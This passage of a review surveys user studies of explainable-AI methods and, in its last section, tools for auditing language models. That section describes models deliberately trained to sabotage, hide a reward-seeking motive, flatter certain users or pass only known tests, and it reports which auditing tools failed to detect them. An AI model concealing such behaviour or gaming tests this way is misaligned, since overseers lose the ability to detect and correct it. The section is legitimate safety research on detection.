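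In a smaller experiment, novices seemed to benefit more. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to choose insulin doses for 40 cases. Four were juniors with one to three years of experience, and four were seniors with at least four years. The researchers measured how far each dose was from the one a panel of specialists recommended.

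| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, in units of insulin | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Clinicians' confidence, from 1 to 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

Accuracy improved significantly among the juniors but not among the seniors, while both groups became more confident. Across all eight participants, adding the explanation to the AI's dose made no significant difference to accuracy, so much of the juniors' improvement may have come from the dose itself. With four people in each group, a significant result for one and a non-significant result for the other is weak evidence that the groups differed.

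He and colleagues also tested faulty explanations on ten cases, made by shuffling which factors had which effects. These reduced the benefit of the AI's help and sometimes reversed it, especially for juniors. The measure combined accuracy with confidence, so it is unclear how much worse the doses became. Still, as in the bird experiment, less experienced people seem to be more vulnerable to wrong explanations.

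### What clinicians prefer

Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed to go to hospital. Each prediction came with SHAP scores, a small decision tree and a diagram of probabilities called a Bayesian network. SHAP was the favourite overall and rated highest for being understandable and helping with the decision, but preferences varied by specialty. Infectious disease specialists chose SHAP 72% of the time, while emergency doctors chose it 44% of the time and the tree 36%. One emergency doctor liked the tree because it resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors already use.

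The clinicians also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although the researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that half of the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones:

(86 − 50) / 50 = 72%

A prediction counted as "wrong" if it differed from what doctors had decided during the pandemic, and some of those cases may have been borderline. The clinicians saw all three explanations before answering, and nobody saw a prediction without explanations. So the study does not show that SHAP caused the high agreement, or that a less popular method would have led to better decisions.

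More experienced clinicians tended to agree with the AI more often, whereas one would expect them to agree less if experience helped them catch its errors. The three clinicians who said they were familiar with AI agreed less, between 70% and 80% of the time. Ten people are too few to establish either pattern. Jackson and colleagues also cite two studies of whether knowing about AI improved clinicians' decisions. One found no effect, and the other found a harmful effect.

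Whether an explanation improves performance depends more on whether it helps the user judge the case than on how easy it is to read. The melanoma explanations named features that dermatologists use to make the diagnosis. The neurosurgeons' heat map did not name such features, and it made no significant difference to their accuracy. Some users ask for this kind of content. In *Help Me Help the AI* (2022), a study of people who use a bird identification app, several were dissatisfied with heat maps because these showed which parts of a picture mattered but not why. Designers can test explanations that meet such requests, while a high rating for clarity may only mean that the chart was quick to read. Two of Bergomi and colleagues' clinicians, who thought aloud as they worked, spent an average of 17 seconds on the SHAP scores and more than 30 on the tree.

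### Data scientists and their own tools

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, tested whether developers' knowledge of machine learning makes them ideal users of SHAP and generalised additive models. They planted problems in a dataset about people's incomes and gave it to 11 data scientists, along with a trained model and one of these two tools. One of the problems was the missing-value bug that Chen, Johnson and colleagues later gave to crowd workers, in which many high earners have a false age of 38.

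Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything odd about age, and only one noticed that the data listed the same type of employer under three different names. On average, they found fewer than three of the six issues but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant saw that being 38 had the largest positive effect on income and could not say why, but decided that it made sense.

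Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. Almost half did not understand what the charts' scores represented, and for each type of chart, fewer than 6% could describe the scores accurately. Some participants saw charts manipulated to show the least important features as the most important. The manipulation made them less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it.

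People with more machine learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deployment. But experience didn't guarantee that they would notice problems. One participant with two months' experience worried about the spike in age, while another with four years' experience found no warning signs in manipulated charts. The survey had no group without a tool, so we can't tell from it whether the tools did more good than harm.

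Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, added that comparison. They assigned 119 machine learning practitioners to one of five set-ups and asked five multiple-choice questions about a similar income dataset and model:

| Set-up | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No interpretability tool | 59.2% | 19.7 minutes |
| Additive model charts | 44.2% | 3.9 minutes |
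| SHAP charts | 42.4% | 4.6 minutes |
| Microsoft's interactive dashboard | 40.9% | 3.3 minutes |
| Google's interactive What-If Tool | 41.7% | 4.6 minutes |

Every tool lowered accuracy by 15 to 18 points. Each question had five options, and the researchers counted two as correct, so guessing would give 40%. People with a ready-made tool did little better than that.

*Interpretability Gone Bad* attributes this to people settling for an answer that seems good enough. Many chose the option that stood out most in the chart. People without a tool had to write code, read documentation or use hints. Practitioners who had explanations on the screen from the start spent much less time on the problem and got worse results, but the experiment does not show that explanations contain nothing useful, because some of the hints also led to explanations.

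In an exploratory analysis, prior experience with machine learning or with interpretability tools did not prevent this. Practice with feedback might do more. After such practice, crowd workers with no special training were right about the missing-value bug 67% of the time with SHAP. The comparison is rough, because the crowd workers knew they were looking for a bug, while the data scientists had to become suspicious on their own. But knowing how to find a fault with a particular chart is a different skill from knowing how a model works, and the data scientists had received only a written tutorial in how to find faults.

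### People affected by a decision

A rejected loan applicant may know nothing about credit models, but is the best person to notice that the bank has the wrong income on file. Testing whether an explanation helps applicants spot such errors would be fairly simple. Researchers could give some applicants only the refusal and others an explanation as well. They could plant errors in some of the files and count how many applicants in each group found them, or check whether the changes applicants proposed would reverse the decision.

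None of the experiments above does this. The closest evidence is the preliminary finding that counterfactuals helped people see how to obtain a different outcome, but that finding doesn't show that they could contest or change a decision. The crowd workers who rated the fairness of predictions about defendants were judging other people's cases.

*Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey et al., 2025) reviewed 79 studies that tested explanations with users. The users were domain experts in 29 studies, general users such as students and crowd workers in 33, and a mix of technical and non-technical users in 17. These categories don't separate people with a real decision at stake from other lay participants, so they don't show how many studies tested such people. A student who imagines being refused a loan has less reason to read the explanation closely than someone who has been refused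 one, and has no personal knowledge of the facts to check it against.

Some affected people cannot use the usual visual formats. SHAP and LIME were the most common methods in the review, and both usually appear as charts. Only one of the 79 studies included participants who reported a visual impairment, and it gave few details about them. In a design session with people who have sight loss, Peixoto and colleagues found preliminary evidence that simplified explanations were easier to understand without vision than detailed ones.

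## Can metrics, ratings or simpler tests stand in for real users?

Tests with the intended users are expensive, so most researchers use cheaper substitutes. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences. It found that 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% included a user study.

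A simpler test can replace real users if it ranks methods in the same order as the real task would. As with the simulated users in the furniture and bug tasks, its scores can be too high or too low as long as the order is right.

### Two ways to score faithfulness

Some metrics measure how the output changes when parts of the input are removed. The deletion test removes the pixels that an explanation rates most important, a few at a time, and records how far the model's score falls. Suppose a model is 90% confident that a photograph shows a wolf. If removing the top tenth of the pixels lowers this to 40% under one heat map and to 75% under another, the map with the larger drop counts as more faithful.

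The result depends on what replaces the missing pixels. Researchers have trained a model that tells wolves from huskies largely by the background, such as snow. If the program paints the removed pixels white, the snow still looks like snow, so the model's confidence hardly falls and a faithful heat map gets a poor score. If it paints them black, the confidence may fall only because the picture no longer resembles any photograph in the training data. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, also report the criticism that the test favours explanation methods that use the same replacement in their calculations. A variant retrains the model on the incomplete pictures after each removal so that they no longer differ from its training data, but the score then describes the retrained models, not the original.

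The other family measures how far an explanation overlaps with a known answer. In the "pointing game", a heat map passes if its brightest point falls inside a box a person drew around the object. With the wolf model, this test would fail a map that correctly highlights the snow and pass one that wrongly highlights the animal. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls this confirmation bias, because the network may use different features from the ones people use.

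Researchers can avoid relying on human-drawn boxes by making artificial data and planting the feature that decides the answer. But *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that a model can score well on such data without using the planted feature.

Metrics can also rank the same explanations differently. *DocXEval* (2026) compared how several faithfulness metrics ranked explanations of document-reading models. Some rankings agreed strongly, but two metrics showed no correlation with the others. The method that ranks best could therefore depend on which metric a researcher uses.

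### What happens when an explanation is partly wrong

Even a perfect measure of faithfulness could stand in for real users only if people did better with more faithful explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* tested this with 200 online participants.

Each participant saw curves that wandered up and down at random. Somewhere in each curve, the researchers had added a peak or a valley that took up 30 of its 200 points. A simulated AI labelled curves with the peak as class A and curves with the valley as class B. A heat map highlighted the points that had supposedly determined the label but didn't show the label itself, so participants still had to examine the curve there. They predicted the AI's label for 20 curves with feedback and then for 20 more without it.

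The researchers controlled the correctness of the heat map by sliding it sideways. At 70% correctness, for example, it covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered and nine irrelevant ones beside them. Each person worked at only one level of correctness. Someone guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Correctness of the heat map | Average accuracy | People who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
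| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was significantly lower at 70% and 55% than at 100%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, since the interval ran from a loss of 14.8 points to a gain of 1.7. The researchers could rule out a further loss of 10 points or more between 70% and 55%. A metric could therefore show a clear improvement from 55% to 70% that made little difference to users. Nobody knows where existing explanation methods would fall on this scale, partly because that depends on the metric.

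Many people did poorly even when the heat map was entirely correct. Of the 51 participants in that group, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test curves right, while many of the others scored close to chance. Nine of the 23 high scorers described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Across all four groups, 23 people described only the highlighted area and not the shape of the curve, so some of them may not have understood what the heat map was for.

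This is stronger evidence about faithfulness than a comparison of existing methods. Two real heat maps may differ in faithfulness, but also in how cluttered they look and how much of the picture they cover, and any of these could affect users. Here only the position changed, while the colours, smoothness and general appearance stayed the same. People also couldn't rely on everyday knowledge with the curves, as they could with photographs of animals.

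This control made the task artificial. Real explanations can be wrong in ways other than a sideways shift, such as scattered noise. Everyone saw a heat map, so the experiment also can't show whether a 70% correct heat map is worse than none.

### Heat maps that scored well

Earlier studies compared metric scores with human performance on photographs. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay people whether a network had labelled pictures correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and some also saw a heat map. For correctly labelled pictures, the researchers checked whether people did better when the heat map overlapped more closely with a box around the object.

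There was almost no relationship, with correlations from −0.12 to 0.22 across two heat-map methods, two sets of pictures and three overlap metrics. These correlations compare pictures explained by the same method, so they do not directly test whether the metrics would rank methods correctly. People can also recognise many objects without help, so a better heat map has little to add.

In the same experiment, one group saw heat maps from a program that finds the most eye-catching object in a picture without using the network being explained. On a broad set of everyday pictures, this group was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 72.6% and 73.9% for the groups with real explanations and 72.4% for the group with no heat map. The differences among the three heat maps were not significant, so these results give no reliable basis for ranking them.

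The highest accuracy on those pictures, 76.1%, came from showing users three similar photographs from the training data. Overlap metrics cannot score this kind of explanation because it doesn't highlight parts of the picture. On pictures of dog breeds, however, showing similar photographs lowered accuracy from 61.7% to 57.2%.

Colin and colleagues did compare the ranking of methods. They collected data from 1,150 people and tested six heat-map methods on three tasks. People studied pictures with the model's predictions and heat maps, then predicted the model's output for new pictures without any heat map. One task used the wolf and husky model. Another used leaves from two plant families that non-experts struggle to tell apart, and the third used two kinds of fox that a standard network often confuses. The paper reports accuracy relative to a group without explanations, but its figures can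 also be converted to uplift in percentage points, averaged over three rounds of testing:

| Method | Wolf or husky | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | +20.9 | +7.4 | −6.3 |
| Occlusion | +13.3 | +7.4 | −4.5 |
| SmoothGrad | +12.4 | +9.8 | −4.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | +9.5 | +8.3 | −1.3 |
| Gradient × Input | +4.1 | +4.5 | −3.2 |
| Saliency | +4.0 | +9.6 | +0.1 |

The top three methods in the wolf column were significantly better than no explanation. For leaves, only SmoothGrad, Saliency and Integrated Gradients were significantly better. No method helped with the foxes.

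The deletion test did not predict these results. In the two tasks where explanations helped, the least useful methods were among those with the best faithfulness scores. Colin and colleagues suspect that focusing on faithfulness may even make explanations less useful, but six methods per task are too few to establish that. The methods' explanations also looked different from one another, a problem the experiment with curves avoided.

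The appearance of the highlighted areas was a better guide. The heat maps helped less when the areas highlighted for the two classes looked alike, as they did with the foxes. As with the neurosurgeons' map, people could see which areas the network used but not what mattered in them. A deletion score cannot detect this problem, because removing a fox's ears may change the output a great deal whether the network used their shape, size or colour.

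### Ratings and simplified tasks

Researchers can also test explanations with people but give them an easier task, or ask them which explanation they like. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues tried both in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020), using a simulated AI that judged whether meals exceeded a certain fat content and was right 75% of the time.

The AI's explanations either showed four similar plates of food or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the simplified task, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, other people judged the meals with the AI's advice, and 65 of them saw both kinds of explanation.

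| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Simplified task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Real task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. In the real task, most people preferred the ingredient list, although they caught significantly fewer of the AI's mistakes with it. A designer who relied on either the ratings from the real task or the equal accuracy in the simplified task would have missed this weakness.

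The case against the simplified task is weaker if overall accuracy is what matters. The explanations tied in the simplified task, and overall accuracy in the real task did not differ significantly between them either. The tie in the real task depends on how often the AI is right. Under the formula for two-option decisions, overall accuracy with an AI that is right 75% of the time is 74.3% with similar plates and 72.8% with ingredients. If people behaved the same way with an AI that was right half the time, overall accuracy would be 70.5% and 64.5%.

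Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks gave different results because people have to study the explanation to predict the AI's answer, but when judging a meal they can skip an explanation that takes effort and accept the AI's advice. A small follow-up supports this. Eleven people did the real task while thinking aloud, which probably made them pay more attention to the explanations, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the simplified task.

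Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best explanations of animal pictures. ProtoPNet won overall, but people with no experience of explanation methods preferred ACE. Before the survey, the researchers had to redraw all the explanations in the same visual style because the original formats had confused people in a pilot study.

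In fraud review, metrics failed to predict even people's impressions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of SHAP, which differ mainly in what they substitute for a missing feature. The 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews on fraud and other risk datasets, some without an explanation. The version that substitutes zero had the best deletion score, but it was also the version people were most likely to find confusing. People were less confident when explanations concentrated on a few features, though designers often assume such explanations are easier to use.

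No version improved accuracy, though three clearly raised confidence. The study therefore could not test whether the metrics rank methods by how much they improve decisions, but it does show that higher confidence is a poor sign of a better explanation.

*Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) similarly found that automatic scores for counterfactuals matched people's quality ratings only weakly, and that combining several scores did not reliably improve the match. Even a closer match would not have shown that the scores identify explanations that help people, because people in the meal experiment preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching errors.

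### A case where the automatic score worked

*Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) found much better agreement between an automatic score and people. It evaluated methods that describe what a single neuron in an image network responds to, such as "dog". The description "dog" scores well if the neuron's activation tends to be high for pictures with a dog and low for pictures without one.

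The score requires labels for which pictures contain a dog. These come from SigLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, in the automatic version and from crowd workers in the human version. The researchers compared five methods on 100 neurons from each of two networks. The scores below are correlations between activations and labels, so higher is better.

| Method | Network 1, automatic | Network 1, human | Network 2, automatic | Network 2, human |
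|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.241 | 0.178 | 0.297 | 0.151 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.190 | 0.150 | 0.185 | 0.123 |
| INVERT | 0.187 | 0.126 | 0.134 | 0.077 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.153 | 0.158 | 0.105 | 0.067 |
| MAIA | 0.140 | 0.122 | 0.150 | 0.094 |

Linear Explanations ranks first in both versions for both networks. For the second network, the whole order is the same. For the first, Describe-and-Dissect moves from fourth to second, but its human score is so close to CLIP-Dissect's that chance could explain their order. The paper also reports human scores that take SigLIP's judgements into account. These agree more closely with the automatic ranking for the first network, but that agreement is partly circular.

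The researchers used the automatic score to choose which methods to test on people, so the study could not show whether the score had rejected a good method. The human test cost only $720. The agreement still suggests that SigLIP could replace the crowd workers in similar comparisons later.

Matching the workers' judgments is easier than predicting whether an explanation improves a decision. SigLIP and the workers both judge whether a picture contains a certain thing, and the rest of the calculation is identical. The workers don't have to learn how the network behaves, decide whether to trust it or notice when it is wrong. A description of a neuron, or of a feature in a sparse autoencoder, could score high with both and still not help someone find a fault.

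### Checking a metric against a task

Moshkovitz and colleagues propose that researchers validate each metric against a specific task that people perform, an approach they call task-grounded objective evaluation. For example, "explanations with fewer features are better" would be treated as a hypothesis about debugging, and a study with people would have to support it before anyone used the number of features to choose a debugging tool. The simulated users that Chen, Johnson and colleagues trained for individual tasks fit this approach, since the researchers checked them against crowd workers on the same tasks.

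A small invented example shows how the check would work. Suppose developers look for faults in a model with one of four explanation methods, and researchers measure the uplift from each. They also calculate two automatic scores:

| Method | Uplift, in points | Removal score | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +14 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| B | +9 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| C | +3 | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| D | −2 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

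Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orders agree, from 1 for identical orders to −1 for opposite ones:

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of methods and d is the difference between a method's two ranks. People's results give the order A, B, C, D, while the removal score gives B, C, A, D. The two ranks differ by two for A, by one for B and C, and by zero for D, so Σd² is 4 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 6 and ρ is 0.4. The overlap score only swaps A and B, so its ρ is 0.8.

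The overlap score would lead a developer to choose B and lose 5 points of uplift, despite its correlation of 0.8. Four methods also provide very little evidence. Four of their 24 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.8, so a meaningless score would do this well one time in six. If researchers tried 20 unrelated meaningless scores, there would be a 57% chance that at least one matched the human order perfectly. They should therefore choose the metric using some methods and test it on others.

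The human results have margins of error too. If the uplifts for A and B were each uncertain by 8 points, their true order would be unclear, so ranking them in the opposite order would be only weak evidence against a metric. Whether the metric ranks A and D correctly would be a better test, because the gap between them is large.

A metric validated on one task needs to be checked again on another. In Colin and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between how well methods did on the wolf task and on the leaf task is about −0.2. Some of this may be noise, because the uplifts for leaves are close together, but Saliency came last in one task and second in the other. Even a full experiment with people classifying wolves and huskies would have been a poor guide to which heat map helps with leaves.

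Moshkovitz and colleagues present validated metrics as a cheaper way to complement studies with people, not replace them. Like simulated users, these metrics can help researchers choose which methods to test on people. A different kind of explanation would need its own study, since a metric validated on heat maps may not be able to score an explanation made up of three similar photographs.

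## Do tools that read a language model's activations help auditors?

Before an AI company releases a language model, auditors look for unintended behaviour, such as telling users what they want to hear or quietly sabotaging certain tasks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how well a human auditor and an automated agent could do this together at Anthropic. The pair identified three models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag two harmless ones. But the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing. Tools that read activations could matter more in a harder case, where a model behaves normally in most conversations and denies any hidden behaviour when asked.

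The user in tests of these tools is usually an AI agent, a language model that can message the model under investigation, call tools and write a report.

### The auditing game

Marks and colleagues (2025) created an auditing game that several later studies reuse. They trained a language model to do whatever it believed would score well with a reward model, a program that grades a language model's answers during training. This motive led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes and avoiding advice to see a doctor, and the model concealed the reason for them. Teams of human auditors investigated the model without knowing the motive. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it. The teams had to discover what all the habits had in common, so noticing a single habit, such as the chocolate, was not enough.

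People who have learned the answer cannot play again, so researchers now often use AI agents instead. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent working alone solved the game 13% of the time and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%. A fair test of a tool therefore has to allow the same number of attempts with and without it.

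### How the tools work

Karvonen and colleagues trained activation oracles to answer questions about a language model's activations. They used about a million example questions with known answers, such as whether the activations came from a positive film review or which words came just before them. An auditor runs the target model on a prompt, copies some of its activations into the oracle's input and asks a question in plain English, such as what the model's secret word is. The training examples did not include models with secrets, so the oracle has to generalise to answer such questions.

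A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without needing a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure how well its second model rebuilds the activation from that description:

share explained = 1 − (mean squared error of the rebuilt activation) / (mean squared distance from the average activation)

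The second model would score 0 if it always returned the average activation, regardless of the description. A perfect reconstruction would score 1, and the NLAs in the paper scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good score shows only that the description contains enough information to pick out the activation. A false description can do that too, much as the nickname "Curly" can pick out a bald man.

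For example, one NLA given a passage about Korean historical records named a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than specific details, and that claims were more likely to be true if they recurred over several neighbouring words. The rate of false claims in their NLAs stayed roughly flat during training. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues found that false claims increased during training in NLAs for open models, and they proposed a training change that curbs the increase.

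In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested NLAs on auditing tasks, such as recognising that a hint had misled a model or that a model had silently made something up. Every score improved early in training, but extended training lowered some of them. So training an NLA longer to get a closer match does not guarantee a more useful tool.

A steering vector changes a model's activations instead of describing them. Researchers make one by recording the activations for contrasting texts, such as honest and dishonest answers, and subtracting the second set from the first. Adding the difference to the model's activations as it writes should make its answers more honest, and the auditor can compare these answers with the normal ones.

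### What the tools' developers found

The developers' own tests are mostly encouraging. On the models that hint at a secret word without saying it, the activation oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that used activations. In another test, where a model secretly followed coded instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier activation tool scored 52%. The oracle matched or beat the best earlier method of any kind on three of four auditing tests.

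However, with a score of 21%, the oracle missed the word in almost four out of five attempts. Karvonen and colleagues did not train it to express uncertainty, so it often answers even when it has little evidence.

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises another problem. An oracle may reconstruct the text around an activation and answer from that, in which case the auditor could have just read the text. Asking about facts that the text doesn't contain can rule this out. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of invented people, then gave each model only a person's name and asked the oracle about that person's favourite food, sport and so on. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models, up from about 5% before its training, and 35% of the time for Claude Haiku 3.5. So oracles can extract some information that is not in the text, but not reliably.

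The best evidence for NLAs comes from a version of Marks and colleagues' game in which the auditor is an AI. Anthropic reports that the auditor found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. It could not see the data that had implanted the motive in either case. In a typical successful attempt, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the answer and found text that connected the chocolate with known biases of reward models.

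How much the NLA helped depended on which training data the agent could search. When the agent could search only the early training documents, which included those describing the biases, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing. When it could search all the training data, it mostly looked through later stages of training, which didn't include those documents, and the NLA did help.

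The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agent found. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from inside the model. This change is reasonable because such evidence can be sound, but it can only benefit auditors with tools for looking inside the model.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A game with a single target cannot show how a tool performs in general. AuditBench contains 56 models, built by implanting each of 14 behaviours in four ways. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others depend on the context. For example, one model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

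The auditor is an agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigates until it has written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then submits ten guesses. It succeeds if another language model judges that any guess describes the implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues tested 13 configurations, one with ordinary chat alone and 12 with chat plus a single extra tool. They ran the agent 16 times per model and configuration, so each overall success rate for a single tool comes from 896 runs.

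| Extra tool | Success rate | Uplift, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chat) | 35.5% | – |
| Many varied text completions | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Many varied user messages | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Many varied answer openings | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three techniques, without automatic variation | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
| Results from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

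The three best tools don't read activations. Each uses another language model to write many different prompts, runs the target on all of them and gives the agent the results. The target may continue a piece of plain text, write what a user might say, or continue an answer that the tool has started. These techniques didn't help the agent when it had to write the inputs itself.

Five of the 12 tools read or alter activations. They are activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which shows which next words an activation already favours. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had prepared the target:

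| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against disclosing it | Average uplift from the five tools, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that describe it | Weaker | +6.7 |
| Example conversations | Weaker | About 0 |
| Documents that describe it | Stronger | −3.5 |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 |

The groups are the same size, so the gains and losses almost cancel out. Honesty steering accounts for much of the loss. The other four tools averaged roughly 3 points above ordinary chat, judging from the published figures. Activation oracles and the other kind of steering did best, each beating ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours.

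On one version of a model that argues against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone, eight with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle. But two of the prompt-generating tools led to success in 15, so even here the agent did not need to read activations.

None of the activation tools helped with the model that favours Anthropic researchers. Another tool had this model write users' messages, and many of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent a hypothesis to test, and it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 on another.

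No tool of any kind raised success by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group of models, which learned from conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure.

### When good evidence doesn't help the agent

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked whether the tools' output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools produced this evidence but still did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and give three reasons for it.

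Agents often use their tools poorly. In two-thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never tried it. When agents could supply the first words of an answer, they often chose words that the target model would probably have produced anyway.

A tool can also distract an agent from work it would otherwise have done well. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and about half of these agents used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries. Honesty steering made models admit to faults they did not have, and the agents then investigated these false leads.

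Finally, an agent may see the evidence but not understand it. One model cheats at programming problems by writing code that passes only the known tests. The sparse autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but agents then asked general questions about puzzles and coding. The data scientists who did worse with ready-made charts than without them had a similar difficulty. In both cases, a score for the quality of the tool's output would have overestimated how much the tool helped.

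### How the choice of test models affects the results

The same activation tools helped auditors with one group of AuditBench models and hindered them with another. But the behaviour was stronger in some versions than in others, so a tool may have looked better on some models only because they showed the behaviour more often.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, or mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training recipes and adjusted each one so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

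The tools' success still varied widely with the training recipe. A recipe that made one quirk easy to find often made another hard to find, and the ranking of recipes also changed between tools. Activation oracles revealed the quirk 41.1% of the time on average in models trained directly. New models trained on those models' answers showed the quirks about as often, but the oracles' success fell to 16.3%. Two teams could therefore test the same oracle on the same quirks and get success rates that differ by a factor of 2.5 because they trained their models differently.

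The most realistic recipe, which built the quirk into part of the model's normal training, usually produced some of the lowest scores for oracles and steering. The tools generally did best when they could compare the model with a version that lacked the quirk, which auditors of a new commercial model may not have. The experiment used models with only about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing every tool on models from many recipes, with the quirk equally strong in each.

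How well auditors do without activation tools also depends on how researchers build the test models. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), these auditors did better on models that put their bias into words more often (rank correlation 0.79), so activation tools have less to add on such models.

### Explaining behaviour that nobody implanted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid this problem by studying behaviour that arises in ordinary use. All four authors had also worked on activation oracles, and two of them led the work on NLAs, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result. Their procedure, CHIVE, has four steps:

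1. Run the target model on thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collect 30 responses to each.
2. Have an AI investigator read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour.
3. Have the investigator edit the prompt, collect 30 new responses and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. It repeats this with roughly 10 to 15 different edits.
4. Have a separate AI judge check how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

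In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and then adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and 26 of 30 responses misstated the range. The names "max" and "min" caused the error, which occurred in only one of 30 responses when the investigator changed them to "a" and "b".

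Each edit becomes a test question with a known answer. A predictor agent reads the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. The correct answer is "yes" if the measured change was at least 50 points and "no" if it was 15 or less. The researchers left out cases in between. The baseline agent has only the conversation and the proposed edit. Each of the other agents can also call one activation tool up to five times.

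Each score below is the probability that an agent rates a randomly chosen "yes" case higher than a randomly chosen "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores cover 1,294 questions about Gemma.

| Predictor agent | No tool | Activation oracle | NLA | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

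None of the tools helped any agent, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The tools did not help with a second target model, Qwen3-8B, either. Allowing more tool calls made no difference, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings. These agents are much stronger than the one in AuditBench, so a weak agent can't fully explain the disappointing results.

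### Why the tools did not help

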